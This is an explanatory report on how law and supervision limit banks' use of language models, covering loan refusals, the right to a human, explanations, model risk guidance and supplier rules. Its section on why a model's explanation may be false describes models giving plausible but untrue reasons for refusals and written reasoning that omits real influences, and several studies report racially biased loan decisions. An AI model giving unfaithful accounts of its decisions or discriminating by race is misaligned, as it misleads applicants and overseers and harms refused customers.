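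Ireland's finance minister, Simon Harris, described it as "the right to speak to a real person" (Law Society Gazette's *Stronger protection comes in for financial-product purchases*). That is a fair summary, although the person could presumably type replies in the same chat window instead of speaking. In practice, business hours limit the right more. A customer opening an account at 10 p.m. on a Saturday may have to wait until Monday or sign without help. Signing without help is less risky for the many products that let the customer withdraw within 14 days.

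The right to insist on a person costs a bank much less than having employees approve every reply. Suppose customers ask for a person in 3% of 10,000 daily conversations and each request takes eight minutes. That is 40 hours of work a day, or five employees. Reading 10,000 replies for a minute each would take 21. But the right doesn't catch fluent errors that the customer doesn't notice. Neither do alerts triggered by a customer's frustration or the opt-out that Hong Kong's supervisor expects.

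### Knowing that it is a machine

Customers who think they are talking to an employee won't ask for one. The EU's AI Act therefore requires companies that provide chatbots to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A bank that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own name can count as the provider. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as scheduled, although the EU postponed other parts of the act in July (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026)).

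Some US states have their own disclosure rules. Utah, for example, requires a business to disclose that it is using generative AI if a consumer clearly asks. Rules on reaching a person have made less progress. In August 2024 the CFPB announced plans for a rule that would let customers reach an employee by pressing a single button, but it never issued one. In July 2025 Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which would require companies to disclose their use of AI in customer service and transfer customers to a person in the US on request. An American bank whose chatbot gives customers no way to reach a person may still break the rules on unfair or abusive practices, but customers have no simple right to demand a person.

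### When software refuses a loan

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is the older of the EU's rules on automated refusals and has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

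Cutter's *Explain Yourself* calls this a default prohibition with exceptions. A lender may decide automatically if doing so is necessary for a contract with the customer, the law authorises it, or the customer explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the customer obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In practice, banks can refuse loans automatically if they offer a human review afterwards.

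Under 2018 guidance from EU data protection authorities, a bank's decisions still count as "solely" automated if an employee just clicks "confirm" on every refusal. The authorities expect the employee to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, ruling in case C-634/21 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost all applicants with poor scores. If the Court of Justice had accepted SCHUFA's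 argument, nobody could have given the applicant a proper explanation, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The same reasoning probably covers a supplier whose language model rates applicants for several banks. The outcome is less clear when a bank runs its own model and its own employee signs the refusal, because it depends on whether the employee really makes the decision. Employees who almost always agree with the model may still be deciding, but the bank would need other evidence that they read the files.

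In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer refused because of an automated credit assessment is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data (C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that handing over a complex formula isn't enough, because few people could understand it. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the outcome may be more useful. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it has to show them to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

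In November 2025, the Commission proposed relaxing Article 22 so that a lender could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The UK, which kept the article when it left the EU, has already relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. British firms can now make most significant decisions automatically without relying on one of the old exceptions. They still have to tell the customer, offer human intervention and provide a way to contest the result.

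### The new right to a second look

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, gives borrowers a stronger right to insist on a person than the GDPR does. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" plans, but not mortgages. Article 18, which the legal site Lawplayer reproduces, applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee sign the refusal. Read literally, the article applies even if a language model only pulls the figures out of a customer's bank statements and an employee does the rest.

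The customer can then ask the bank for:

- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- a chance to express their own point of view
- a review of both the assessment and the decision.

A bank that refuses a loan must tell the customer without delay and mention the automated processing, the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. This notice may matter more than the right itself, because few people would otherwise know they could ask for a human assessment. If the refusal rests on a credit database, the bank must also disclose which database it used and what it found there. A separate article requires lenders to tell customers when a personalised offer is based on automated processing of their data (Library of Congress (2023)).

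A review doesn't entitle the customer to the loan. The bank may lend only if the assessment indicates that the customer is likely to repay as agreed, so a reviewer can't overrule a correct refusal out of sympathy. Article 18 doesn't set a deadline for the review or require a different employee to carry it out.

The directive also restricts the data that the assessment may use. It rules out sensitive data, such as health, religion, ethnic origin or union membership, and data from social networks. A bank can comply fairly easily with a traditional scoring model, which uses only the fields the bank gives it. But bank statements can contain payments to a clinic, a church or a union. If a bank gives a language model the whole statement, it can't be sure that these payments don't influence the assessment. It would be safer to remove them first.

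The rules took effect on 20 November 2026. Two days later, Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026) reported that implementation still varied between countries. According to the Law Society Gazette, 23 countries were late with their national laws in January. Mortgage applicants have less protection. Under the 2014 mortgage directive, a lender must tell them if their application is refused and, where relevant, that the refusal was based on automated processing. To get a review, they must rely on the GDPR, whose right to one covers only decisions that were solely automated.

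### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. It also classes systems that assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance as high-risk. A chatbot that explains fees is not high-risk. A tool that assesses only businesses, such as the regional bank's "AI Approver Assistant", is not high-risk either, unless some of the borrowers are sole traders.

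Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate, that includes built-in limits that the system can't override, as In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* describes. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias. A bank that uses such a system must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

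None of this requires a person to approve each loan. Human-on-the-loop oversight could be enough, with the system deciding on 5,000 applications a day and a trained team monitoring the results. This monitoring protects customers as a group, whereas a review under the Consumer Credit Directive corrects the decision about one customer.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance weren't ready (Cooley). The act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that harms them, but only where no other EU law already provides that right (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). It's less clear whether this right is also postponed, because it sits in a different chapter from the delayed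 duties but depends on the same high-risk classification. A postponement would hardly matter for a refused consumer loan, since the Consumer Credit Directive already provides a right to an explanation.

In December 2026 the EU rules stand as follows:

| Rule | What the customer gets | In force? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human review of a solely automated decision | Since May 2018 |
| Distance contracts directive | An employee to talk to before signing | Since 19 June 2026, where countries have implemented it |
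| AI Act, chatbot disclosure | Notice that they are dealing with AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Explanation and review if software was involved | Since 20 November 2026, where countries have implemented it |
| AI Act, credit scoring | Trained people who oversee the system | From 2 December 2027 |

### The American right to a reason

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements it, includes rules on how lenders communicate refusals (PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal*). A lender that refuses a consumer's completed application must send an adverse action notice within 30 days. The notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days.

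The reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must be the main ones and must accurately describe the factors it actually considered. Statements such as "You did not meet our internal standards" or "Your score was too low" are not enough. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes.

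These laws do not require a person to make or reconsider the decision. An American bank can use software to refuse a loan within seconds, send a correct notice and ignore the applicant's reply. From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require many businesses that automate significant decisions, including lending decisions, to offer an opt-out or an appeal to a person. But the state's privacy law exempts data already covered by federal financial privacy law, so it does not cover most bank lending.

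The CFPB explained in May 2022 that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. In September 2023 it added that a lender can't tick the nearest reason on Regulation B's sample form if the real reason is something else. Both statements were interpretations, but Regulation B itself requires specific and accurate reasons, so the duty doesn't depend on how the agency's current leadership regards the guidance.

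On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, effective from 21 July, that amends Regulation B's provisions on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule's abstract lists no change to adverse action notices (CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026)). Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking policy harms one group more than others without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it. The regulation had recognised this principle since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026), but the agency now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover it. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged (Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026)).

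Lenders still can't ignore disparate impact, and intentional discrimination remains illegal everywhere. Refused applicants may still try to bring disparate-impact claims themselves under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026)), and the principle survives in many states' laws, including New Jersey's (Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*). The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015.

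### Why a model's explanation may be false

Both the American notice and the European explanation have to give the real reasons for a decision. A language model can write a clear and polite explanation of any refusal in seconds, but the way it produces the explanation doesn't ensure that the reasons it gives are the real ones.

Suppose a model has processed an application and written "refuse", and an employee asks it why. The model predicts an answer that fits the application, the refusal and the question. It doesn't look up a record of the calculations that led to "refuse". Its training text contains many loan refusals blamed on high debts or a short time in a job, so if the application shows a recent change of job, the model may well give that as the reason, whether or not it affected the decision.

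Many newer models write out their reasoning before they decide. This should help, because the decision then follows from text that includes the reasoning. But the reasoning can leave out something that influenced the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents a method for finding such omissions and applies it to decisions on hiring, university admissions and loans. The method looks for factors that change a model's decisions but that the model mentions in less than 30% of its written reasoning. For the loan task, models acted as loan officers and approved or rejected 2,500 synthetic applications.

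To decide whether a factor matters, the method compares decisions on pairs of applications that differ in that factor and counts how many change. In an invented example, adding a detail turns 60 approvals into refusals and 20 refusals into approvals. If the detail had no effect, the changes should split roughly evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20

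Chance alone would produce a value this high less than once in 100,000 times. The method also requires stronger evidence when it tests many factors, since some would otherwise pass by luck.

The method found influences that models hadn't mentioned. But in 83% of the model and factor combinations where it reported no hidden bias, the factor affected decisions and the model had mentioned it. The other 17% showed no significant effect. Written reasoning therefore often reveals what a model is responding to. A bank should read it but can't assume that it mentions every influence.

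A bank can test an explanation by changing the supposed reason and running the application again. If the stated reason is a short time in the job, the bank can change five months to five years. It should run each version several times because the model's output is partly random. If the result is still a refusal every time, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. The test also shows what would have changed the result, which is the kind of information the EU court suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

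It's usually better for a fixed formula to make the decision, using income and debts that the language model extracts from the documents. The reasons for the decision then come from the formula, and the model only puts them into readable sentences. The model can still extract a wrong figure, but an employee can check a figure against the document much more easily than they can check a model's explanation of its own decision.

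### Race and language models' loan decisions

Several studies have tested what happens if a language model makes the decision. In most of them, researchers create pairs of applications with identical finances, change only the applicant's race or a name associated with it, and compare the model's decisions.

In 2024 Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang made 6,000 versions of 1,000 real American mortgage applications by varying the applicant's race (two options) and credit score (three options). The AI models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants. At a low credit score of 640, the main model approved 95% of white applicants and less than 80% of Black applicants with the same finances. On average, a Black applicant needed a score about 120 points higher than a white applicant to have the same chance of approval, on a scale from 300 to 850. When the researchers told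 the model to avoid bias, the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates shrank.

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tested five models and varied how much information they received. A simple prompt gave little more than a credit score and the applicant's race, and an expanded one added details such as income, loan amount and the loan's size relative to the home's value. With the simple prompt, one set of results showed a racial gap at 51% of the credit scores tested. The added details generally made the gaps smaller and less frequent, which suggests that models rely more on race when they have little other information.

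The study compared its results with the gaps that Popick found in real mortgage lending in 2022. In Popick's data, the interest rate gap before any adjustment was 13.1 basis points (0.131 percentage points), or about $390 a year on a $300,000 loan. With the simple prompt, three of the five models produced a gap at least that large. With the expanded prompt, four of the five exceeded the smaller gap that remained in Popick's data after adjusting for similar details.

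Newer work looks at subtler forms of bias. In June 2026 Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MortarBench*, tested models on questions that arise when a lender processes a mortgage. They found that models were systematically biased in whom they perceived as foreign, depending on whether the applicant had an English name. This could matter because lenders ask about citizenship and residence. The best model reached an F1 score of 80.8%. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's findings that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct findings that it makes:

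F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were equal, the model would miss about one in five correct findings, and about one in five of its own findings would be wrong. Calibrating the models' confidence raised the best score to 83.6% and reduced the bias. Some of the researchers work for Tidalwave, which builds mortgage software, so they have an interest in showing that general models need such additions.

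A model may also treat applicants equally in a test and still be biased internally, as the title of *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) suggests. The paper used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, with 15 Black-sounding and 15 white-sounding names, to examine models' decisions and internal workings. Such internal bias could affect decisions when the bank changes the prompt or updates the model.

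Lending without language models isn't perfectly fair either. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) analysed real American applications from 2018 and 2019 and found that adjusting for factors such as credit score, income and down payment roughly halved the racial and ethnic gaps in refusals. Discrimination and factors missing from the data may each explain part of the rest. The experiments on language models avoid the problem of missing factors because their paired applications are identical by design. But they often tell the model the applicant's race or name, which a sensible bank would remove, and several of the models tested are now old.

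Human review of individual loans is a poor way to find this kind of bias. An employee who reviews a Black applicant's refusal sees one file with a weak credit score and a plausible reason for refusing. The employee can't see that the model would have approved an identical white applicant. Only the bank can find that out, by running thousands of paired tests on the system. European banks can use invented names in these tests, which avoids most of the difficulty of handling real customers' ethnic data. Cooley notes that the July 2026 changes to the AI Act allow banks to use such data to detect bias only where strictly necessary.

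The change to Regulation B makes such tests less urgent for American lenders, which is unfortunate. A model that treats two otherwise identical applicants differently because of their names is arguably discriminating directly, which remains illegal. But if it responds to a postcode or a style of writing that correlates with race, nobody at the bank intended to discriminate, and before the change, disparate impact was the most natural basis for a claim.

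### One refused loan

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 Elena applies through her bank's app for a €12,000 personal loan over four years. She lives in an EU country that has implemented the Consumer Credit Directive. She takes home €2,900 a month and spends €1,750, which leaves €1,150. At 8% interest the monthly payment would be

12,000 × (0.08/12) / (1 − (1 + 0.08/12)⁻⁴⁸) = €293

The bank requires customers to have at least €300 left each month after the payment. Elena would have €857, so she qualifies. But the language model that reads her bank statements misclassifies a monthly transfer of €900 to her own savings account as a loan repayment. It calculates that she would end each month €43 below zero and rejects her application. The bank then has the model write the explanation. Elena started a new job five months ago, and the model writes that she has not been with her employer long enough.

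If Elena had wanted to discuss the loan with an employee beforehand, the directive on distance contracts probably wouldn't have helped, because consumer credit has its own rules on explanations. She has much stronger rights after the refusal. The bank must tell her without delay that it used automated processing, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how she can contest the decision. She asks for all three things that Article 18 offers.

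A careless reviewer might check that she changed jobs in July, find the explanation convincing and confirm the refusal. Experiments on people who oversee lending algorithms suggest this is a real danger. A careful reviewer would recalculate her budget from the statements. If the reviewer then ran the application again with five years in the job, it would still be refused, but it would be approved if the €900 were removed. The reviewer would then know the true reason for the refusal, and the bank could grant the loan.

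Suppose instead that an employee had approved the original refusal after a quick look. The bank could argue that the decision wasn't solely automated, so Article 22 of the GDPR didn't apply, though it might lose that argument if employees nearly always follow the model. Elena's right to a review under the Consumer Credit Directive would be the same, because the assessment still involved automated processing. The AI Act's oversight duties don't apply until December 2027. They might then help the bank notice that its model often misreads transfers between a customer's own accounts, but they wouldn't reopen her case.

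Now suppose Elena lives in Ohio and all the amounts are in dollars. The bank has until 31 December to send the notice. If it copies the model's explanation, it breaks Regulation B, because her time in the job was not the reason. She has no way of knowing this. The stated reason is plausible, her credit report contains no mistake to dispute, and nobody has to look at her file again.

A correct notice would give a reason such as excessive obligations in relation to income. Elena has no debts, so she would see the mistake and could call the bank. The bank might well fix it, since it would like to earn the interest, but the law doesn't require it to reconsider. If the notice were false and she ever discovered that, she could sue for her actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. More likely, she would wait until she had been in the job for a year or two and apply again, while still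 moving $900 a month into her savings.

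## What limits language models in a bank's internal work?

Banks can use language models quite freely for internal work such as summarising files, writing code and drafting reports, and few rules require a person to approve the output. The main limits come from supervisors' views on how to manage models, confidentiality duties and rules on outside suppliers. Anti-money-laundering work has further limits because the reports are secret and a mistake in one can lead the police to an innocent person.

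### What the 2011 guidance asked of a model

In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should manage model risk. Model risk is the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017. It defined a model as a method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". A typical example is a formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default.

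The guidance asked banks to validate a model in three ways:

- Validators check that the model is conceptually sound, which means that its theory, assumptions and data suit its purpose.
- They monitor it in use, to see whether it still works as customers and markets change.
- They compare its estimates with what actually happened.

Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 3% chance of defaulting within a year. The bank should expect about 300 defaults. If the borrowers' defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be

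√(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 17

If 420 borrowers default, the result is seven standard deviations too high, and the bank knows that something is wrong. (Defaults rise together in a recession, so real validators allow a wider margin.)

The validators had to be independent of the model's builders and influential enough to get the model changed. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance also called for the bank to review every model at least once a year and for the board or its delegates to approve the bank's policies yearly. For a supplier's model, the bank was supposed to get evidence of how the supplier had developed it, validate it independently and have a plan in case the supplier failed.

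### Why generated text fits it badly

If a bank buys access to a language model that summarises loan files, its validators can't do much to assess the model's conceptual soundness. The supplier probably won't disclose the training data, and the theory behind the model, predicting the next token, doesn't explain why a summary should be accurate. The validators can test the model, but they can't examine its assumptions as they would those of a formula with 20 variables.

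Comparing outputs with outcomes is even harder, because no later event shows whether a summary was right in the way that a default tests a prediction about a borrower. Somebody has to read the file and judge the summary. At 40 minutes a file, checking 300 summaries takes 200 hours, and two competent credit officers may disagree about whether a missing detail matters. The model may also write a different summary of the same file the next day.

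A yearly review relies on the model staying much the same between reviews. But a supplier can replace a language model several times a year, so the version that passed validation in January may no longer be in use by June.

It's doubtful whether SR 11-7 covers a summary. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the 2011 definition of a model allowed inputs based on expert judgement only if the output was quantitative. On a strict reading, a language model that scored a borrower from 1 to 10 counted as a model, but one that wrote a paragraph about the same borrower did not. Examiners read the definition less strictly. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026) that supervisors had gradually stretched the guidance beyond its original purpose.

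In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body, asked the agencies to clarify how their guidance on models and suppliers applied to AI. In its letter, CBA (2025) said the guidance set out important principles that should apply to banks' use of AI, so banks did not necessarily want to drop it. Keeping those principles seems reasonable. It makes sense to define a language model's purpose, test it before use and have someone independent question the results, but the methods for doing so need to change.

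### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. These are the main changes:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods in general | Only complex ones, not simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |
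| Size of bank | No threshold at the Federal Reserve or OCC | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Frequency of review | At least yearly | Up to the bank |
| Suppliers' models | Development evidence, independent validation and a contingency plan | Validation, an understanding of the model and monitoring of its results |
| Departing from it | Unclear consequences | No criticism for that alone |

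A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves each bank's own risk management to determine the right controls for tools that the guidance doesn't cover, so a bank still has to control its language models.

The agencies also wrote that they would not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds the word "alone", so the agencies can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The latter is a broad category that American supervisors have long used against badly run banks.

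Many banks use a statistical model to decide which transactions look suspicious, then a language model to write up the case. The guidance's new scope covers only the statistical model, even though the language model is harder to test. On the same day, the agencies withdrew their 2021 statement on managing the risk of models in anti-money-laundering work. But none of the guidance is enforceable, so the difference between the two tools is smaller in practice than the scope suggests.

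The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* seems right to complain that bankers must sort out the problems of AI agents for themselves. Another, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also seems right to warn them not to read the exclusion as permission to do nothing.

The agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. (Five agencies published a similar request in 2021, but that was before banks used language models widely.)

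### What American examiners ask

Banks face questions about AI even without detailed guidance. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 12 June 2026 that regulators had begun asking about it in routine examinations. Tolomia (2026) explains in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that the questions cover governance, suppliers and kill switches. Banking Exchange's *US banking regulators step up scrutiny of AI adoption* adds data access and describes the examiners as gathering information for now.

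An examiner might ask who at the bank is responsible for the tool that summarises loan files, which customers' files it can read, what happens if the supplier has an outage, and who can switch it off. These questions are easy to answer for one approved tool but much harder if 40 teams have each added AI features to their existing software.

On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for assessing generative AI and agents. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", in line with a recent executive order by President Trump. The framework has 16 components, including human oversight, privacy, suppliers and testing. It sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Many will presumably still read it closely, since they can learn from it what examiners may ask.

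The OCC's framework bases risk on what could go wrong and how much the system does by itself, not on how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps employees write drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors, such as whether a decision is reversible and how it affects customers. By these standards, a tool that drafts meeting notes is low-risk, while one that drafts reports to the police is riskier, even though both only write text for employees.

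The framework lets a bank choose human-in-the-loop review depending on the consequences, but doesn't require it for any particular task. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

In September 2026, the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published a guide for examiners with questions, documents and risk tiers for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, most of them far below the $30 billion threshold in the federal guidance. A small bank may therefore find its state's questions about AI more specific than the federal guidance on models.

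Bowman argues for lighter controls on low-risk uses of AI. In *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she said that a bank should be specific about how it uses AI and whether the use is material to its business or legal obligations, and that this should determine how strict the controls are. A requirement that suits a large bank with complex systems may not suit a small one. A week later, according to Orrick (2026), Bowman said that banks should build on their existing risk management, and that using AI directly in credit decisions raises more substantial legal problems than other uses.

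Light checks make sense for low-risk tools, but they are safe only if the bank reviews from time to time what employees use those tools for. A bank with two compliance officers would waste their time if it made them validate a tool that tidies up meeting notes. But the tool's risk depends on how employees use it, and they may well start pasting loan files into it because it works.

Examiners also have less power than they did to act on weak controls. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC raised the threshold for criticising banks, to focus on material financial risks rather than process and documentation (Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*). Weak control of a language model usually first appears as a process or documentation problem, such as a missing test or an incomplete list of tools. An examiner who finds such a problem may now have to wait until it causes real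 damage before criticising the bank.

In October Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called on federal agencies to scrap new limits on bank examiners because of AI-related risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people who said regulators were by then stepping up their efforts to contain such risks. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, takes a middle position, arguing that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely (*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, 2026).

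### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Other countries have kept language models within their guidance or written new guidance for them.

In the UK, the PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, which are mostly large banks. Its definition of a model includes methods whose output is qualitative, so a tool that writes summaries can count as one. If it does, the bank should list it in an inventory, rate its risk, have independent people validate it and put a senior manager in charge of model risk overall.

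Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published guideline E-23 in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI methods and refers to "results", which need not be numbers. As in the UK, the intensity of the checks depends on the risk.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore instead proposed guidelines specifically for AI in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and AI agents. Each firm would list its uses of AI and rate them by impact, complexity and how much the firm relies on them. Riskier uses would need stronger testing, monitoring and human oversight. Firms would have 12 months to adapt after the final version is issued.

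Expectations for the tool that summarises loan files differ by country. A large American bank decides for itself how to control it. A large British bank should probably treat it as a model and validate it, and a Canadian bank will have to consider doing the same from May. A bank in Singapore would rate the tool under the proposed guidelines, and heavy reliance on the summaries would worsen the rating. None of these documents requires an employee to approve every summary, and like the American guidance, they set expectations, not legal duties. An international bank may find it simplest to follow the strictest version everywhere.

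### Customer data and the early chatbot bans

The first limits that many bank employees noticed were their employers' restrictions on using the models, which were unrelated to accuracy. In February 2023, JPMorgan Chase restricted staff use of ChatGPT, about three months after its release. Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo imposed similar restrictions around the same time. JPMorgan described its decision as part of its normal controls on outside software, not a response to an incident.

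If an employee pastes a customer's loan application into a public chatbot to get a summary, the text goes to a company that has no contract with the bank for handling it. Depending on the settings, that company may store the text, let its staff read it or use it to train a later model. The bank has disclosed the customer's income and debts to an outsider, and human review can't undo that, even if the summary is excellent.

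Several laws limit banks' use of language models by restricting how they share information. In the UK, banks have owed customers a duty of confidentiality since a court ruling in 1924, with exceptions for consent, legal compulsion, the bank's own interests and a duty to the public. In the US, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 restricts how financial firms share customers' private information, but lets them give it to service providers under suitable contracts. The GDPR likewise lets a bank use an outside company to process personal data only under a contract that limits what the company does with it. An American bank also can't show its examiners' reports to outsiders without permission, because the reports legally belong to the supervisor.

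Banks dealt with the problem mainly by buying the same kind of model on different terms. In 2024 JPMorgan gave about 60,000 employees a tool called LLM Suite, which lets them use outside companies' models within the bank's own controls. Such contracts typically forbid the supplier to train on the bank's data and limit how long it stores prompts. The bank can also keep its own logs.

An approved tool can still leak information inside the bank. Banks have to keep some departments apart so that, for example, a trader doesn't learn that colleagues are advising a company on a secret takeover. If the tool's search program covers every document in the bank, a trader who asks for news about that company might get a summary of the takeover plan. The search program therefore has to apply each employee's access rights before it passes any documents to the model. Once the model has read the plan, it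 can mention it even if instructed to keep it secret.

### Suppliers, DORA and updates

Most banks rent their language models, so rules on outside suppliers matter as much as rules on models. In June 2023, American agencies issued joint guidance covering the whole relationship with a supplier, from checking it beforehand to ending the contract. Bowman called the guidance vague in its scope and application, and in September 2026 the agencies proposed a new version (Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026)).

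The EU has a binding law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Banks must keep a register of their contracts for information technology services, and each contract must state where the supplier processes data and how the bank can get it back. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also:

- give the bank and its supervisors the right to inspect and audit the supplier
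- oblige the supplier to report developments that could materially affect the service
- include an exit plan, so that the bank can switch suppliers or do the work itself.

A function is critical or important if, among other things, its failure would seriously impair the bank's compliance with financial law. A tool that drafts most of a bank's money-laundering reports might meet that test, because a long outage could make the bank miss its deadlines, but a tool for meeting notes would not.

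DORA works less well for long chains of suppliers. A bank may buy software for detecting money laundering from one company, and that software may use a second company's language model running on a third company's computers. The bank has a contract only with the first company. In November 2025, EU authorities put 19 technology suppliers under direct supervision as critical to the financial sector. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not specialised AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

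DORA also deals mainly with outages, cyberattacks and lost data. If a model stays online but leaves a payment out of a summary, the omission is not clearly an "incident" in that sense.

The rules on models and the rules on suppliers both apply to updates. A supplier may change a model without changing its name, and the bank's test results then no longer describe the model its employees are using. Many suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version, but usually only until the supplier retires it. A bank should try to negotiate a contract with a fixed version and a long notice period, because it needs time to test the replacement.

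A newer model isn't always better for the bank's purpose. GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, omitted key facts more often than its predecessor on one test. Suppose a bank gives 200 old cases to both versions of a model, and the old version omits an important fact in four while the new one does so in ten. If we treat these as two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.035 × 0.965 × 2/200) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

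where 0.035 is the average omission rate. The observed difference is 3 points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so the bank can't be sure that the new version is worse. With 1,000 cases and the same rates, it would be almost certain. Few banks will want to have people read 1,000 cases every time a supplier updates its model, which is a good reason to update rarely.

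### Reports that the customer must not know about

Banks must report suspected money laundering to the authorities. In the US, they send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A bank generally has 30 days to file after it first detects the facts that justify a report. It must not tell the customer about the report, and an employee who deliberately reveals one risks a fine of up to $250,000 and five years in prison. In the UK, a bank employee who tips off a customer can go to prison for up to two years.

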